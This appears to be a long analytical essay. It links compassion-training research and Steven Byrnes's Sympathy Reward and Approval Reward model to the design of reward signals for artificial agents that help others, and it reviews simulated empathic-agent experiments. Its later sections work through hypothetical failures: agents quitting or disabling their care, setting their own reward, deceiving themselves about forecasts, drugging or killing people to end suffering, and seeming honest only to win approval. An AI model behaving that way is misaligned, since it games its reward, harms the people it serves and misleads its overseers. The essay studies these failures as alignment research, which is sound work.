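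The brain scans are also ambiguous. Weng's team measured how closely activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in deliberate control, rose and fell with activity in the nucleus accumbens. Compassion trainees in whom this connection strengthened tended to give more (p = .07), which the researchers interpret as valuing the victim's welfare more. Among reappraisal trainees, a stronger connection went with giving less. Whether the change accompanies more or less generosity may depend on what people are trying to achieve. The researchers had also expected changes in the amygdala and insula to predict giving, but found no reliable relationship.

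Researchers often use mediation analysis to test whether compassion training increases helping by increasing feelings of warmth. Suppose training raises warmth by 1 point and donations by $3, and that within both the trained and untrained groups, people who score 1 point higher on warmth give $2 more. Researchers would multiply the 1-point increase by $2 per point and attribute $2 of the $3 increase in donations to warmth.

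Random assignment justifies the claim that training raised warmth, but not that warmth raised donations. People who want to please the researchers may both report more warmth and give more. The calculation would then produce the same $2 even if warmth had no effect on giving.

In *Compassion meditation increases optimism towards a transgressor*, Koopmann-Holm, Sze and colleagues (2020) invited people to answer a murderer's request for letters. Those who had taken an eight-week compassion class wrote more optimistic letters than people in three other conditions, but their letters were not reliably more sympathetic or forgiving. The researchers attribute the optimism partly to the class leading people to value positivity more. That may well be right, but people who value positivity could write cheerful letters for many other reasons.

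Mediation analysis is more useful for casting doubt on an explanation. Lim's meditators were no better than the control group at recognizing emotions in faces and voices, so that skill probably doesn't explain why more of them gave up their seats.

A stronger test would assign people to a course that increases warmth, a course that reduces distress, both or neither, and check that each course changed only its target. Weng's comparison of compassion and reappraisal training comes closest, because reappraisal aims to reduce distress without increasing concern. The reappraisal trainees were less generous than the compassion trainees, which suggests that reducing distress is not enough to produce the same generosity. But they had practised on stressful events in their own lives, so the training may not have reduced their distress at other people's suffering by much.

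### How long the effects last and how much people give up

| Experiment | When researchers tested helping | What helping required |
|---|---|---|
| Leiberg and colleagues | Two to five days after a one-day course | Time, or a 25% chance of needing the key later |
| Weng and colleagues | Right after two weeks of training | Up to $5 |
| Condon's group | After an eight-week course | A seat |
| Lim and colleagues | After a three-week course | A seat |
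| Ashar's trial | After a four-week course | Up to $100 of earnings |
| Böckler and colleagues | During the last five weeks of each module | Small sums in games, up to €50 for charity |

None of these results shows that people stay more helpful once they stop practising. Even the women in Leiberg's study could attend evening sessions between the course and the test. The ReSource team tested some participants again 4.5 or 10 months after the training ended, but left those results for a separate paper.

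Trainees did help strangers, including ones they had never pictured while meditating, but helping required little sacrifice. In Batson's experiments, even people who felt a lot of concern helped less when it meant taking the most painful shocks and they could easily leave. None of these compassion training studies gave trainees a comparable choice or varied how easily they could leave, so a trainee who gave up a seat might have wanted the woman on crutches to be comfortable, or might have wanted to stop feeling awkward while she stood.

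## What a reward signal must track for an agent to help

An artificial agent will learn to do whatever increases its reward signal. If the agent is meant to help a woman on crutches by giving up its seat, its designer has to decide whether the signal depends on her discomfort or on the agent's awareness of it. Psychologists can leave open why a trainee gives up a seat in the same situation.

Steven Byrnes has proposed how the human brain might produce a signal of this kind. Nobody has yet found the circuits he describes, but his proposal is detailed enough to show how a single signal could teach people both to help those who are suffering and to ignore them.

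### From noticing a person to receiving a reward

The steering system sends rewards and punishments, but it has very little information about the world. A person's knowledge of their friends is stored in the learning system, mainly the cortex, as unlabeled patterns. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes asks how the steering system can react to a friend's pain if it can't interpret those patterns. His answer has five steps, which can be illustrated with a nurse who enters a room where a man is in pain.

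1. Innate detectors in her brainstem respond to his face, voice or movements and turn on a flag that means "thinking of a person". Learned predictors can turn on the same flag when she remembers him at home.
2. The flag briefly draws her attention away from her own bodily sensations. Her brain's model of feelings then settles on whatever best fits her other thoughts, which are about the man. A predictor that has learned from her own pain and pleasure responds to this simulated feeling, and because the flag is on, the steering system treats the feeling as his.
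3. A friend-or-enemy setting determines the sign. If he counts as a friend, his displeasure punishes her. If he counts as an enemy, it rewards her, which Byrnes identifies with spite.
4. A quick rise in her arousal when she recognises him tracks how much seems to be at stake, and makes the response stronger or weaker. Most people react more to their boss's mood than to a neighbour's, even if they like both equally.
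5. The steering system sends the resulting reward or punishment.

Byrnes draws this as a diagram, but a rough formula summarises it:

reward = flag × apparent pleasure × friend-or-enemy sign × arousal

If the flag is 1, the man's apparent pleasure is −5, and the sign and arousal are both 1, the nurse receives a reward of −5. If he seems unimportant and her arousal is 0.2, she receives −1. If he is an enemy, making the sign −1, and her arousal is 1, she receives +5.

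The simulation in the second step lasts a fraction of a second. Byrnes says it may be just a learned association between a person and a feeling, so the nurse need not have shared affect in the full sense, or feel anything like the man's pain. The flag provides a simple self-other distinction.

Batson's example of the unconscious accident victim is harder to explain, because the victim has no feeling to simulate. Byrnes could reply that the bystander imagines how the victim will feel on waking, since in his account an imagined feeling is enough to produce reward or punishment.

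Byrnes also suggests that being overwhelmed, his term for very high arousal, feels bad in itself. This resembles Eisenberg's view that people who become too aroused think mainly of their own discomfort. If Byrnes is right, helping may not immediately end an overwhelmed nurse's punishment, because a difficult rescue can keep her arousal high, and leaving the room may calm her sooner.

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and learned predictors, fairly confident about the simulation, and much less sure about the circuit that combines them. He still called the circuit a sketch when he released the third version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* in May 2026. Experiments on rats give it only loose support. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only one they are friendly towards, which fits the friend-or-enemy sign. Byrnes acknowledges that the rats may simply find a companion's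 happy squeaks rewarding, which wouldn't require them to simulate its feelings.

### One punishment and several ways to end it

The circuit produces Sympathy Reward when a friend seems to feel good or bad. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists five ways this reward can fail to respond to someone's suffering, each affecting a different part of the circuit. The examples in the last column come from other research on people.

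| What the observer does | Effect on the circuit | Similar behaviour in people |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks about something else | The flag stays off | Keeping away from a charity table with a picture of a suffering child |
| Notices the sufferer but doesn't see a person | The flag stays off | Denying that a sufferer has a complex inner life |
| Sees the sufferer as an enemy | The sign flips | Losing empathy for someone who supports a rival team |
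| Sees the sufferer as unimportant | Arousal falls, so the punishment shrinks | Thinking less of a victim one has to keep watching |
| Believes the sufferer is fine | The apparent displeasure disappears | Imagining that a sad film ends well |

These failures can be innocent mistakes, but the punishment also gives people a motive to make them. If a thought such as "he's probably exaggerating" makes the nurse feel better, she is more likely to think it next time, even if she never decides to deceive herself. Treating the man's pain would also end the punishment, but it often takes more effort.

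Looking away from someone who is suffering does not always end the punishment of seeing it. Byrnes gives the example of a person who sees a large spider. If only the sight of the spider were punishing, the person would learn to close their eyes. He argues that the brain prevents this by including learned predictions in the reward system, so that merely believing a spider is nearby is punishing. In the same way, a person can feel bad about a friend who is suffering in another country. To escape that feeling, they have to stop thinking about the friend or change what they believe.

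### Why people do not always look away

Ignoring suffering is often easier than relieving it, so Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they ignore one. He offers three explanations.

One is Approval Reward, his name for the reward we get when people we like or admire seem to feel good about us, and the punishment we get when they seem to feel bad about us. He thinks the same circuit produces it when the other person is thinking about us, such as during eye contact. We can also get this reward by imagining someone's approval, so a nurse may enjoy seeing herself as compassionate even when she is alone with a patient.

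Another explanation is anxiety, which can keep a person's attention on something they would rather not think about. Byrnes also points to other innate drives, including love and a general interest in other people.

Approval Reward could also explain why concerned students offered Janet their time even in secret. The sealed envelopes removed real disapproval, but students could still imagine what a friend would think. An experimenter can't prevent that, which makes the explanation difficult to test.

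Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people often feel better after helping than they did before they noticed the suffering. He argues that Sympathy Reward produces only relief when a friend's pain ends. But Sympathy Reward also includes pleasure when a friend feels good, so a friend's happiness at recovering could produce some of the helper's good feeling.

An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing people who relieve a sufferer with people who watch someone else do it. If the glow comes from approval, only the helpers should feel better afterward than before. Batson's concerned participants were glad when a victim escaped shocks even if they had done nothing to help, which fits Sympathy Reward. But this doesn't show whether helping would have produced an additional glow.

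Approval Reward can also give people a reason to stay away from those who are suffering. Byrnes discusses how people commonly blame those who encounter a problem and fail to solve it, but not those who never came near it. He thinks people have learned that they can judge how much someone cares only by watching them with a person who is suffering. If so, a visitor who enters a dying patient's room risks disapproval that someone who stays at home avoids. Visible distress can also win approval without relieving anyone's suffering, as when a person weeps in public over a problem they say they can't solve.

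### One signal or a separate care system

In Byrnes's account, empathic distress and much of compassion begin with the same punishment. They differ in what the person has learned to do about it and in which other rewards are present. Under the parental care hypothesis, compassion instead comes from separate circuits that make a helpless individual attractive to approach.

Byrnes says that evolution could equally well have given the brain one circuit or several, and he believes that love has a separate one. His disagreement with the parental care hypothesis is therefore about how much of compassion Sympathy Reward can explain.

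The best animal evidence doesn't distinguish between them. Mice comforted stressed adults less when researchers silenced preoptic neurons that respond to pups. But Byrnes's best guess is that his "thinking of a person" flag is also in the medial preoptic area. If he is right, silencing neurons there could have prevented the mice from registering a companion at all.

About a week of compassion training raised participants' positive emotion without lowering their negative emotion when they watched people suffering on a screen. This fits somewhat better with warmth having a separate source, because Sympathy Reward alone does not easily explain why participants would feel warmer while the people they watched were still suffering. Byrnes can attribute the warmth to love or to pride in being compassionate, but then Sympathy Reward no longer explains what the training changed.

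A separate care system would not guarantee help either. An agent rewarded for closeness would have a reason to stay with a patient in pain, but it could get that reward without treating the pain.

### Four reward signals compared

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person is about to suffer 5 units in each of four steps, or 20 in total. An agent can help, which ends the suffering at once but loses the agent 8 points, or look away, which loses it 1. It may also be able to quit, which loses it 1 point and stops all further reward and punishment. When nobody is suffering, it may be able to cause the same suffering, losing 1 point, and then relieve it at once, losing 8 more. The agent chooses whatever gives it the highest total.

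Its designer considers four reward signals:

- **Attention penalty:** the agent loses 1 for each unit of suffering that occurs while it is paying attention.
- **Relief bonus:** the agent gains 1 for each unit of suffering it prevents, and loses nothing when it causes suffering.
- **Belief penalty:** the agent loses 1 for each unit of suffering it estimates is occurring, whether or not it is paying attention.
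- **Forecast reward:** the agent forecasts the person's total suffering, including any that has already happened. It gains when the forecast falls and loses when the forecast rises.

| Signal | Watch | Help | Look away | Quit | Cause and relieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention penalty | −20 | −8 | −1 | −1 | −9 |
| Relief bonus | 0 | +12 | −1 | −1 | +11 |
| Belief penalty | −20 | −8 | −21 | −1 | −9 |
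| Forecast reward | 0 | +12 | −1 | −1 | −9 |

With the attention penalty, the agent looks away. If looking away reduced its reward by 10 instead of 1, the agent would help, as Batson's distressed participants did when escape was difficult.

The belief penalty is just as unpleasant for an agent that watches, but looking away doesn't end it. The agent would lose 1 for looking away and still lose 20, so it helps, as long as it can't quit. An entirely negative signal can therefore produce reliable help if escape doesn't remove it. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward falls between these two signals, because it responds to an absent friend's suffering but stops when the person feeling sympathy thinks about something else.

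The first thing to ask about any agent that responds to suffering is therefore whether escape removes the signal. This includes simulated agents that share another agent's internal state. For people, whether compassion would end if they turned away may matter more than whether it feels warm or sad.

The sign of the reward matters when the agent can quit. Watching, helping and looking away are each worth exactly 20 more under the forecast reward than under the belief penalty, so their order is the same. But quitting is worth −1 under both, which is better than helping under the belief penalty (−8) and worse than helping under the forecast reward (+12). An agent that experiences other people's suffering only as a loss therefore has a reason to stop caring about them altogether, if it can.

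Quitting could mean that the agent shuts itself down or disables the part of itself that responds to suffering. With any of the four signals, an agent that could set its own reward as high as it liked would prefer doing so to every option in the table.

The relief bonus avoids punishment, but it rewards the agent for causing suffering and then relieving it, with a net gain of 11 each time. With the forecast reward, the agent loses 20 when it causes the suffering and gains 20 when it relieves it, so its net loss is the 9 deducted for the two actions.

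The forecast has to include past suffering, because otherwise the agent would be rewarded for waiting. A forecast of future suffering alone would fall from 20 to 15, 10, 5 and 0 as the person suffered, so the agent would receive a reward of 20 for watching and only 12 for helping. If the forecast includes past suffering, the total stays at 20 unless somebody intervenes.

### Accurate and biased forecasts

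An agent may not know whether anyone is suffering until it looks. Suppose a person behind a door is equally likely to be about to suffer 20 units or to be fine. An accurate forecast is 10. If the agent looks and finds suffering, the forecast rises to 20 and the agent loses 10 units of reward. If the person is fine, the forecast falls to 0 and the agent gains 10, so the average effect of the news on its reward is zero.

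This holds for any calibrated forecast, one that is neither too high nor too low on average. If looking would change the forecast in a predictable direction, the forecast should already have changed. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid bad news, and it has a reason to seek it, because finding the sufferer lets it earn 12 by helping. It finds the sufferer half the time, so looking earns it 6 on average.

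Now suppose the agent is too optimistic and forecasts only 2 units. If it finds suffering, it loses 18 and then earns 12 by helping. If it finds none, it gains 2. On average it loses 2 by looking, so it does better leaving the door closed. In this example, any forecast below 4 makes avoidance worthwhile. An agent that assumes people are fine will keep getting unpleasant surprises, and it can learn to avoid them by not looking.

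A larger problem arises if the agent can change its forecast without changing the world. If it can convince itself that the person is fine and lose only 1 in doing so, the forecast falls by 20 and the agent gains a net 19, compared with 12 for helping. The belief penalty has the same weakness, since the agent would lose 1 by deceiving itself and 8 by helping. Either signal produces help only if the agent cannot adjust its estimates to increase its reward, or expects the truth to come out and cancel the gain.

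Byrnes describes a related difficulty in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), which discusses how to give human-like motives to an artificial general intelligence that learns as the brain does. Suppose its designers train it to recognise suffering from labelled examples. If they keep training it on new labels, it may eventually enter situations, perhaps involving new technology, where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If they stop, its understanding of the world will keep changing, and what it learned earlier may lose its original meaning. Byrnes thinks designers will mostly have to keep updating it and accept the risk.

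### How the forecast reward differs from reward shaping

The forecast reward resembles reward shaping, a standard technique in which designers add rewards to help an agent learn a task faster. Poorly chosen rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle that received a reward for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on every lap.

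Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that lack a particular form. To use that form, a designer gives every state *s* of the world a score, called its potential and written Φ(*s*). When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. If γ is 1, the agent loses on the way down whatever it gained on the way up, so going round in a circle earns nothing.

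The forecast reward is a potential-based shaping reward, with γ equal to 1 and the potential equal to minus the forecast total, so causing suffering and then relieving it earns no net reward. The relief bonus doesn't have this form, and it rewards an agent for repeatedly causing and relieving suffering. Because the forecast total includes past suffering, the potential has to depend on what has happened as well as on the current state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends potential-based shaping to potentials that depend on the whole history of states.

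Ordinary potential-based shaping is safe because it doesn't change which behaviour is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that this holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. But the forecast reward has to change which behaviour is best to make the agent in the example help. Without that reward, the agent has nothing to gain from helping, so its best choice is to do nothing.

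It can do so because of what happens at the end. For tasks that finish, the guarantee requires the potential to be zero in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but after the last step nothing remains to subtract it. Adding up all the steps of the forecast reward gives

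total reward = first forecast − final forecast − cost of the agent's actions

The agent's total is 20 − 20 − 0 = 0 if it watches and 20 − 0 − 8 = 12 if it helps. Setting the final potential to zero would add 20 to the total however much the person had suffered, making watching worth 20, looking away 19 and helping 12. A forecast of future suffering alone fails in the same way because it always reaches zero by the end.

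*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) also allows final potentials other than zero, but uses them to speed up learning, even though they may change the best behaviour. The forecast reward is meant to change the best behaviour.

This makes errors more serious than in ordinary shaping. A bad potential may slow down an agent learning to ride a bicycle, but it doesn't change where the agent should go. An agent with the forecast reward aims for a low final forecast, so a wrong forecast gives it the wrong goal. The forecast will also change as the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists as unsolved the relationship between how fast such signals change and how stable the learner remains.

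### Forced happiness, false displays and the wrong sufferers

Rewarding an agent only for reducing forecast suffering would be dangerous, even if the forecasts were perfect. Suppose the agent could end a person's suffering by drugging them against their will, with a penalty of 2, or by giving the help they wanted, with a penalty of 8. Its net reward would be 18 for the drug and 12 for the help. Killing the person painlessly would also bring their future suffering to zero.

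Byrnes sees the same tendency in Sympathy Reward, which gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to end someone's struggle even if that person finds it meaningful. He thinks a powerful artificial agent with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin. Rewarding happiness as well as penalising suffering doesn't solve the problem, because people on heroin may feel very good.

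An agent that responds strongly to one person's feelings may also help the person in front of it by harming a stranger, or make someone feel better today in a way that leaves them worse off next year. Byrnes thinks this is the main thing Bloom gets right in his case against empathy, but that Bloom is wrong to treat reasoned compassion as unrelated to empathy. In Byrnes's view, people find compassionate principles appealing largely because of Sympathy Reward.

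An agent that responds to emotion gives people a reason to display it. Someone who exaggerates or fakes pain may receive help that a quieter patient needs more. People may even work themselves into real distress because it gets them help. A designer could make the agent suspicious, but it would then sometimes dismiss real pain, which is one of the failures a care reward should prevent.

The agent may also care about the wrong beings. Byrnes distinguishes indifference to those who can suffer, such as slave owners' indifference to slaves, from concern for things that can't, such as teddy bears. He suggests building detectors for human faces and speech into the agent, and leans towards tuning it to care about people and not animals. Animals would then do well to the extent that people wanted them to. This would make the agent's concern easier to predict, but animals would depend on people, who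 can avoid thinking about animal suffering.

Designers could remove one failure, spite, by fixing the friend-or-enemy sign so that everyone counts as a friend. Byrnes doubts that an agent without spite would be worse at resisting bullies, since sympathy for the victims gives it a reason to act. He worries that an agent that can't feel an emotion may be unable to simulate it in others, so an agent without spite might misread a spiteful person.

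### Approval as a counterweight

Byrnes (2026) argues that Approval Reward would have to balance Sympathy Reward. He thinks most people don't drug their unhappy friends largely because they want to be someone others would approve of. He argues that this wish develops into pride in being honest, following social norms and respecting other people's preferences. An agent with similar pride might refuse to drug someone even if it were certain the drug would make them happy.

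*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that artificial agents that learn from reward won't have this motive unless programmers build it in. If the reward came from outside, with someone secretly pressing a button whenever they noticed a robot following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules. In people, by contrast, the reward depends on their own thoughts, so they can feel ashamed of a plan that nobody else knows about. When a reader asked whether this would be safe in an artificial general intelligence, Byrnes replied that he had strong concerns that it wouldn't work.

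One of his doubts is whether honesty would survive a great imbalance of power. People may be honest partly because they can imagine being caught in a lie, and a sufficiently capable agent might know that nobody could catch it. But he notes that he worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, and that he openly disagrees with people who will think less of him for it, which suggests he is moved more by pride in honesty than by fear of discovery. He concludes that such pride could survive the imbalance, but only if designers set up the agent's motives in the right way.

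Another worry is that an agent that wanted to maximise happiness could respect social norms but gradually shift them until people accepted lives of drugged contentment. Byrnes replies that a foresighted agent would notice what it was doing and could object to it. He also argues that Sympathy Reward would dominate if it were very strong and do nothing if it were very weak, so some strength in between should be useful without overriding the agent's other motives. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting. A setting that worked while the agent was weak might also fail once it had the power to change a whole society's norms.

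Wanting approval can also lead to flattery. An agent that wants a particular person's approval can earn it by being honest or by seeming honest, and Byrnes expects seeming honest to be easier to learn. For an agent that cares for patients, the equivalent would be appearing attentive while the family is in the room.

His favourite plan is therefore to give the agent a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, which he hopes would grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth, but he expects this plan to fail. If it worked, it would help with biased forecasts, because an agent that disliked being wrong would have a reason to open the door and find out whether anyone was suffering.

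## Experiments with artificial agents that share another's state

Several researchers have built simulated agents that do worse when another agent does worse. These experiments can show whether sharing another's distress is enough to make an agent help, but only if the agent could also escape the distress without helping.

### A reward for staying near a set point

A homeostatic agent earns reward by keeping an internal variable, such as energy, near a set point. Its drive, *D*, measures how far the variable is from that point. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, use the reward

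reward = β × (*D* before − *D* after)

where β is a positive constant. A hungry agent gains by eating, loses as it gets hungrier, and earns nothing while its energy stays the same. To couple the agent to a partner, Yoshida and Man add the partner's drive to its own, with a weight *w* of 0.5:

*D* = *D* of the agent + *w* × *D* of the partner

In their simplest task, energy is either high, with a drive of 0.05, or low, with a drive of 3.00. If β is 1, an agent gains about 2.94 when its own energy recovers, and a coupled agent also gains about 1.47 when its partner's energy recovers. Coupling is therefore arithmetically the same as rewarding the agent for improving its partner's condition. Like the forecast reward, this reward depends on change, so starving the partner and then feeding it produces no net gain.

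### Seeing a hungry partner and being coupled to it

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) introduced three tasks. The first is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. At each step, one agent either eats or passes food to a partner that can do nothing for itself. An agent's energy, when high, has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and it stays low until the agent eats. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

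The second task is a corridor with five positions. The food is at the right end and the partner can't leave the left end, so the first agent has to carry food to the partner. In the third, both agents move around an open field, and hunger or an accident can leave either of them unable to move until the other brings food.

Yoshida and Man compared agents that could observe their partner's energy, agents coupled to it, agents with both features, and agents with neither. In all three tasks, only coupled agents learned to help. Coupled agents that couldn't observe the partner's energy passed food often and indiscriminately, while those that could were more likely to pass food when the partner needed it.

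The failure of observation alone is unsurprising, because those agents' reward did not depend on the partner. Passing food also carried a small risk of going hungry. The agents had no reason to keep the partner alive to prolong the episode, since a well-fed agent has no further reward to gain. The experiments show that these agents can learn to use information about a partner when their reward depends on the partner, but don't rule out that observing a need could lead an agent with other motives to help.

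### Learning to read a partner's expression

In the first version, the simulation gave each coupled agent its partner's exact energy. The 2025 version also tested whether an agent could infer its partner's energy. A fixed function turned each agent's energy into an "expression" made of five numbers. The agent learned to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression.

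In the corridor, agents that observed the partner but were not coupled to it kept both alive for about 300 to 370 steps on average. Coupled agents that had learned to read expressions lasted 2,147 steps, and those that could also observe the partner lasted 2,625 or 2,812, depending on the form of that information.

Coupled agents still survived for between 1,125 and 1,628 steps when their decoder was untrained and turned expressions into essentially arbitrary energy estimates. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and can't fully explain it. An inaccurate signal may be enough to get some food to the partner in this task, so surviving for a long time doesn't prove that an agent reads its partner's state accurately.

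The method also depends on both agents expressing hunger in exactly the same way. An agent that used its own expressions to interpret a partner with a different body could mistake the partner's hunger for contentment.

### Cutting the connection

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tested the same idea in an agent that doesn't learn. The agent plans by predicting its own internal state after each possible sequence of actions. Its distress is how far its energy falls below a set point, plus the partner's shortfall multiplied by a coupling strength, λ.

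In the one-step task, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent eats the food when λ is below about 0.91 and passes it to its partner when λ is higher. If it eats, it ends with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19. If it passes the food, they end with 0.54 and 0.44. The food therefore adds about 0.25 to the energy of whichever one eats it, which helps explain why the partner's shortfall has to count for nearly as much as the agent's own before the agent will pass the food.

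In a corridor task, an agent could fetch food from one end and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other. Without coupling to the partner's state, the agent ate the food itself and the partner's energy fell to 0.02. With coupling, the partner ended with 0.27, and the agent ended with 0.605 instead of 0.745.

Sanyal then damaged the coupled agent in different ways, much as neuroscientists use lesions to learn what a brain region does. A sham lesion, which left the coupling intact, made no difference. Removing the coupling or feeding it a wrong value for the partner's energy stopped all helping in both tasks. The agent was therefore responding to its partner's actual state, and an extra distress signal alone was not enough to make it help.

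Sanyal argues that the coupling differs from a social reward because the planner scores only the agent's own predicted state. But one of the four quantities in the score is the coupled distress, so the partner's shortfall lowers the score directly, which weakens this distinction. Sanyal acknowledges that without coupling, information about the partner could not affect the score.

### When no amount of coupling led to help

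Sanyal also varied how quickly the agents used energy and how much they gained from food. Under a low load, the agent in the corridor helped at every coupling strength (λ) tested from 0.25 upwards. Under a medium or high load, it never helped, even when λ was 1.

The agent's failure to help resembles that of a nurse too overwhelmed to enter a patient's room, but the cause is probably different. If too much shared distress had stopped the agent from helping, weaker coupling should have worked better, and it didn't. Sanyal describes the result as a limit on what was feasible. Even under a low load, the agent didn't pass the food until step 9, and it could plan only ten steps ahead.

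Sanyal's agent is more like a person who sees no way to help in time, though it doesn't judge whether it can cope, as people do in Goetz and colleagues' model. Giving the agent more time and a longer planning horizon would test this explanation. If it then helped under a high load, the task had previously been too hard.

### Agents modelled on the brain

Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, built an agent that learns about pain from damage to itself. After hitting a dangerous object, it moves left when it tries to move right. The mismatch puts it in a "pain" state and turns it red. It learns to associate red with pain, so seeing a red partner activates the same artificial neurons as its own pain. Other neurons are active only when the agent itself is in pain, which gives it a simple self-other distinction.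 The agent learned to reach a switch that let its partner out of danger, a task inspired by experiments in which rats freed trapped companions.

*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a later model in which the agent also had a goal of its own. The researchers varied the agent's "empathy level", or how strongly its negative-emotion neurons responded to the partner. At 95%, it helped in every episode once training had settled, even when this took it away from its own goal. At 45%, it helped in three to six episodes out of ten, mostly when it didn't have to go far. At 20% or less, it never helped. The researchers deliberately gave the empathic reward a large weight, so the agent's self-sacrifice at high empathy levels reflects their choice of priorities.

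An agent that strongly shared distress was also easy to exploit. In ten trials where the partner sometimes faked distress, the agent made 124 useful rescues and 63 useless ones, and reached its own goal in only four trials. Faking distress stopped working once the agent also checked whether the partner's surroundings were dangerous. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the deception was crude and a subtler one would be harder to detect. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, instead protect their agents by making their gifts to others depend on relationships they have learned.

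Zhao and colleagues also had three agents clear ten snowdrifts. Each cleared drift earned every agent 6 points, but the agent who cleared it lost 4. The most empathic agents cleared 8.5 drifts on average, while agents with no empathy cleared almost none. This contrast exaggerates the effect of empathy, because agents using a standard learning algorithm without empathy cleared 4.3.

### Could the agents have escaped?

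As with Batson's participants, it matters whether each agent could have ended the shared signal by moving away or not looking.

| Experiment | Source of the shared signal | Could leaving end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and Man, exact energy | The partner's energy, at any distance | No |
| Yoshida and Man, expressions | An expression that is always visible | No |
| Sanyal | An energy value supplied at any distance | No |
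| Feng and colleagues | The partner's colour, until it escapes danger | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, limited view | The emotions of agents within view | Probably |

Yoshida and Man's agents also couldn't learn from reward to misread a hungry partner as well fed, because the part that read expressions was trained only on how accurately it recovered the agent's own energy.

The exception is a version of the snowdrift task in which agents saw only part of the grid. The most empathic agents cleared 8.2 drifts when they could see a five-by-five area and 6.8 when they could see only a three-by-three area. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to agents failing to detect one another, though a narrower view could also make the drifts harder to find.

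Zhao and colleagues' reward may even favour escape, because it rises when the agent's shared emotion changes from negative to normal. That could happen because the other agent feels better or because it has moved out of view. But the study counted cleared drifts, not how far apart the agents stayed, so the results don't show whether any agent learned to keep its distance.

The other simulations correspond to Batson's difficult-escape condition. They show that shared distress can lead an agent to help when helping is the only way to end the distress.

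### An experiment with a way out

Yoshida and Man's corridor could provide a stricter test with few changes. If the partner's energy has fallen to −0.7 and the set point is 0, its drive is 0.49, the square of its energy. One item of food raises its energy to −0.6 and lowers its drive to 0.36. With Yoshida and Man's settings (β = 100 and *w* = 0.5), feeding the partner earns the agent a reward of 6.5. If the partner's drive counted only while the partner was in view, walking out of view would earn 24.5. The agent could then stay beside the food and never return to the partner.

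The experiment would vary whether the signal stops when the partner is out of view and whether the agent can get out of view. If shared distress motivates agents as it seems to motivate distressed people, they should behave like this:

| When the partner's state counts | Partner visible everywhere | Partner not visible from the food |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Help | Help |
| Only while visible | Help | Stay by the food |

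If agents helped in all four versions, shared distress would be enough to make them help in this task, even with an easy escape. If they stayed away only in the last version, their help in the other three would have depended on having no easy escape.

The partner's death should not end the episode, because that would give the agent another reason to keep the partner alive. Agents also need enough time to help, and they have it with Yoshida and Man's settings, since one item of food lasts an agent about 33 steps and a delivery and return takes ten. Another version could let reward influence how the agent reads expressions, to test whether it learns to misread hunger instead of walking away.

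### Whether a robot needs to be vulnerable

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on predicting emotions and performing suitable responses, and that this focus promotes sociopathic behaviour. They propose robots that are themselves vulnerable and share others' feelings. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes their co-author, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, as saying that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". The AI would monitor variables representing its own "integrity" and try to keep them in balance.

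Yoshida and Man's results support the proposal's idea of making others' welfare matter to the agent. They are weaker evidence for making the agent itself vulnerable, because every agent in their experiments had needs of its own. If the agent's own drive were removed from the reward, the partner's drive would still give it a reason to pass food, and it would no longer have to choose between relieving the partner's hunger and its own. Vulnerability may still help an agent understand others, since the agents learned to read a partner's expressions from changes in their own energy.

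### How language models respond to distressed users

Researchers can measure whether language models such as ChatGPT and Claude refer a user to sources of help or end the conversation, but the models' sympathetic wording doesn't establish that they feel anything.

*DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on conversations about crises such as suicidal thoughts. The models were substantially better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it, for example by connecting the user with people who could help. Tests that look only for refusals or harmful replies miss this failure, because a harmless reply can still leave the user without help. Clinicians agreed least about whether a reply had recognised the user's distress, partly because they differed on whether a reply had to name the distress.

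Referrals to professionals are easier to count. *Please Reach Out* (2026) examines how they vary with the severity and type of a user's symptoms and with the earlier conversation. But a referral is ambiguous in much the same way as helping in Batson's experiments, because it may get the user better care or may just be a way to avoid the subject.

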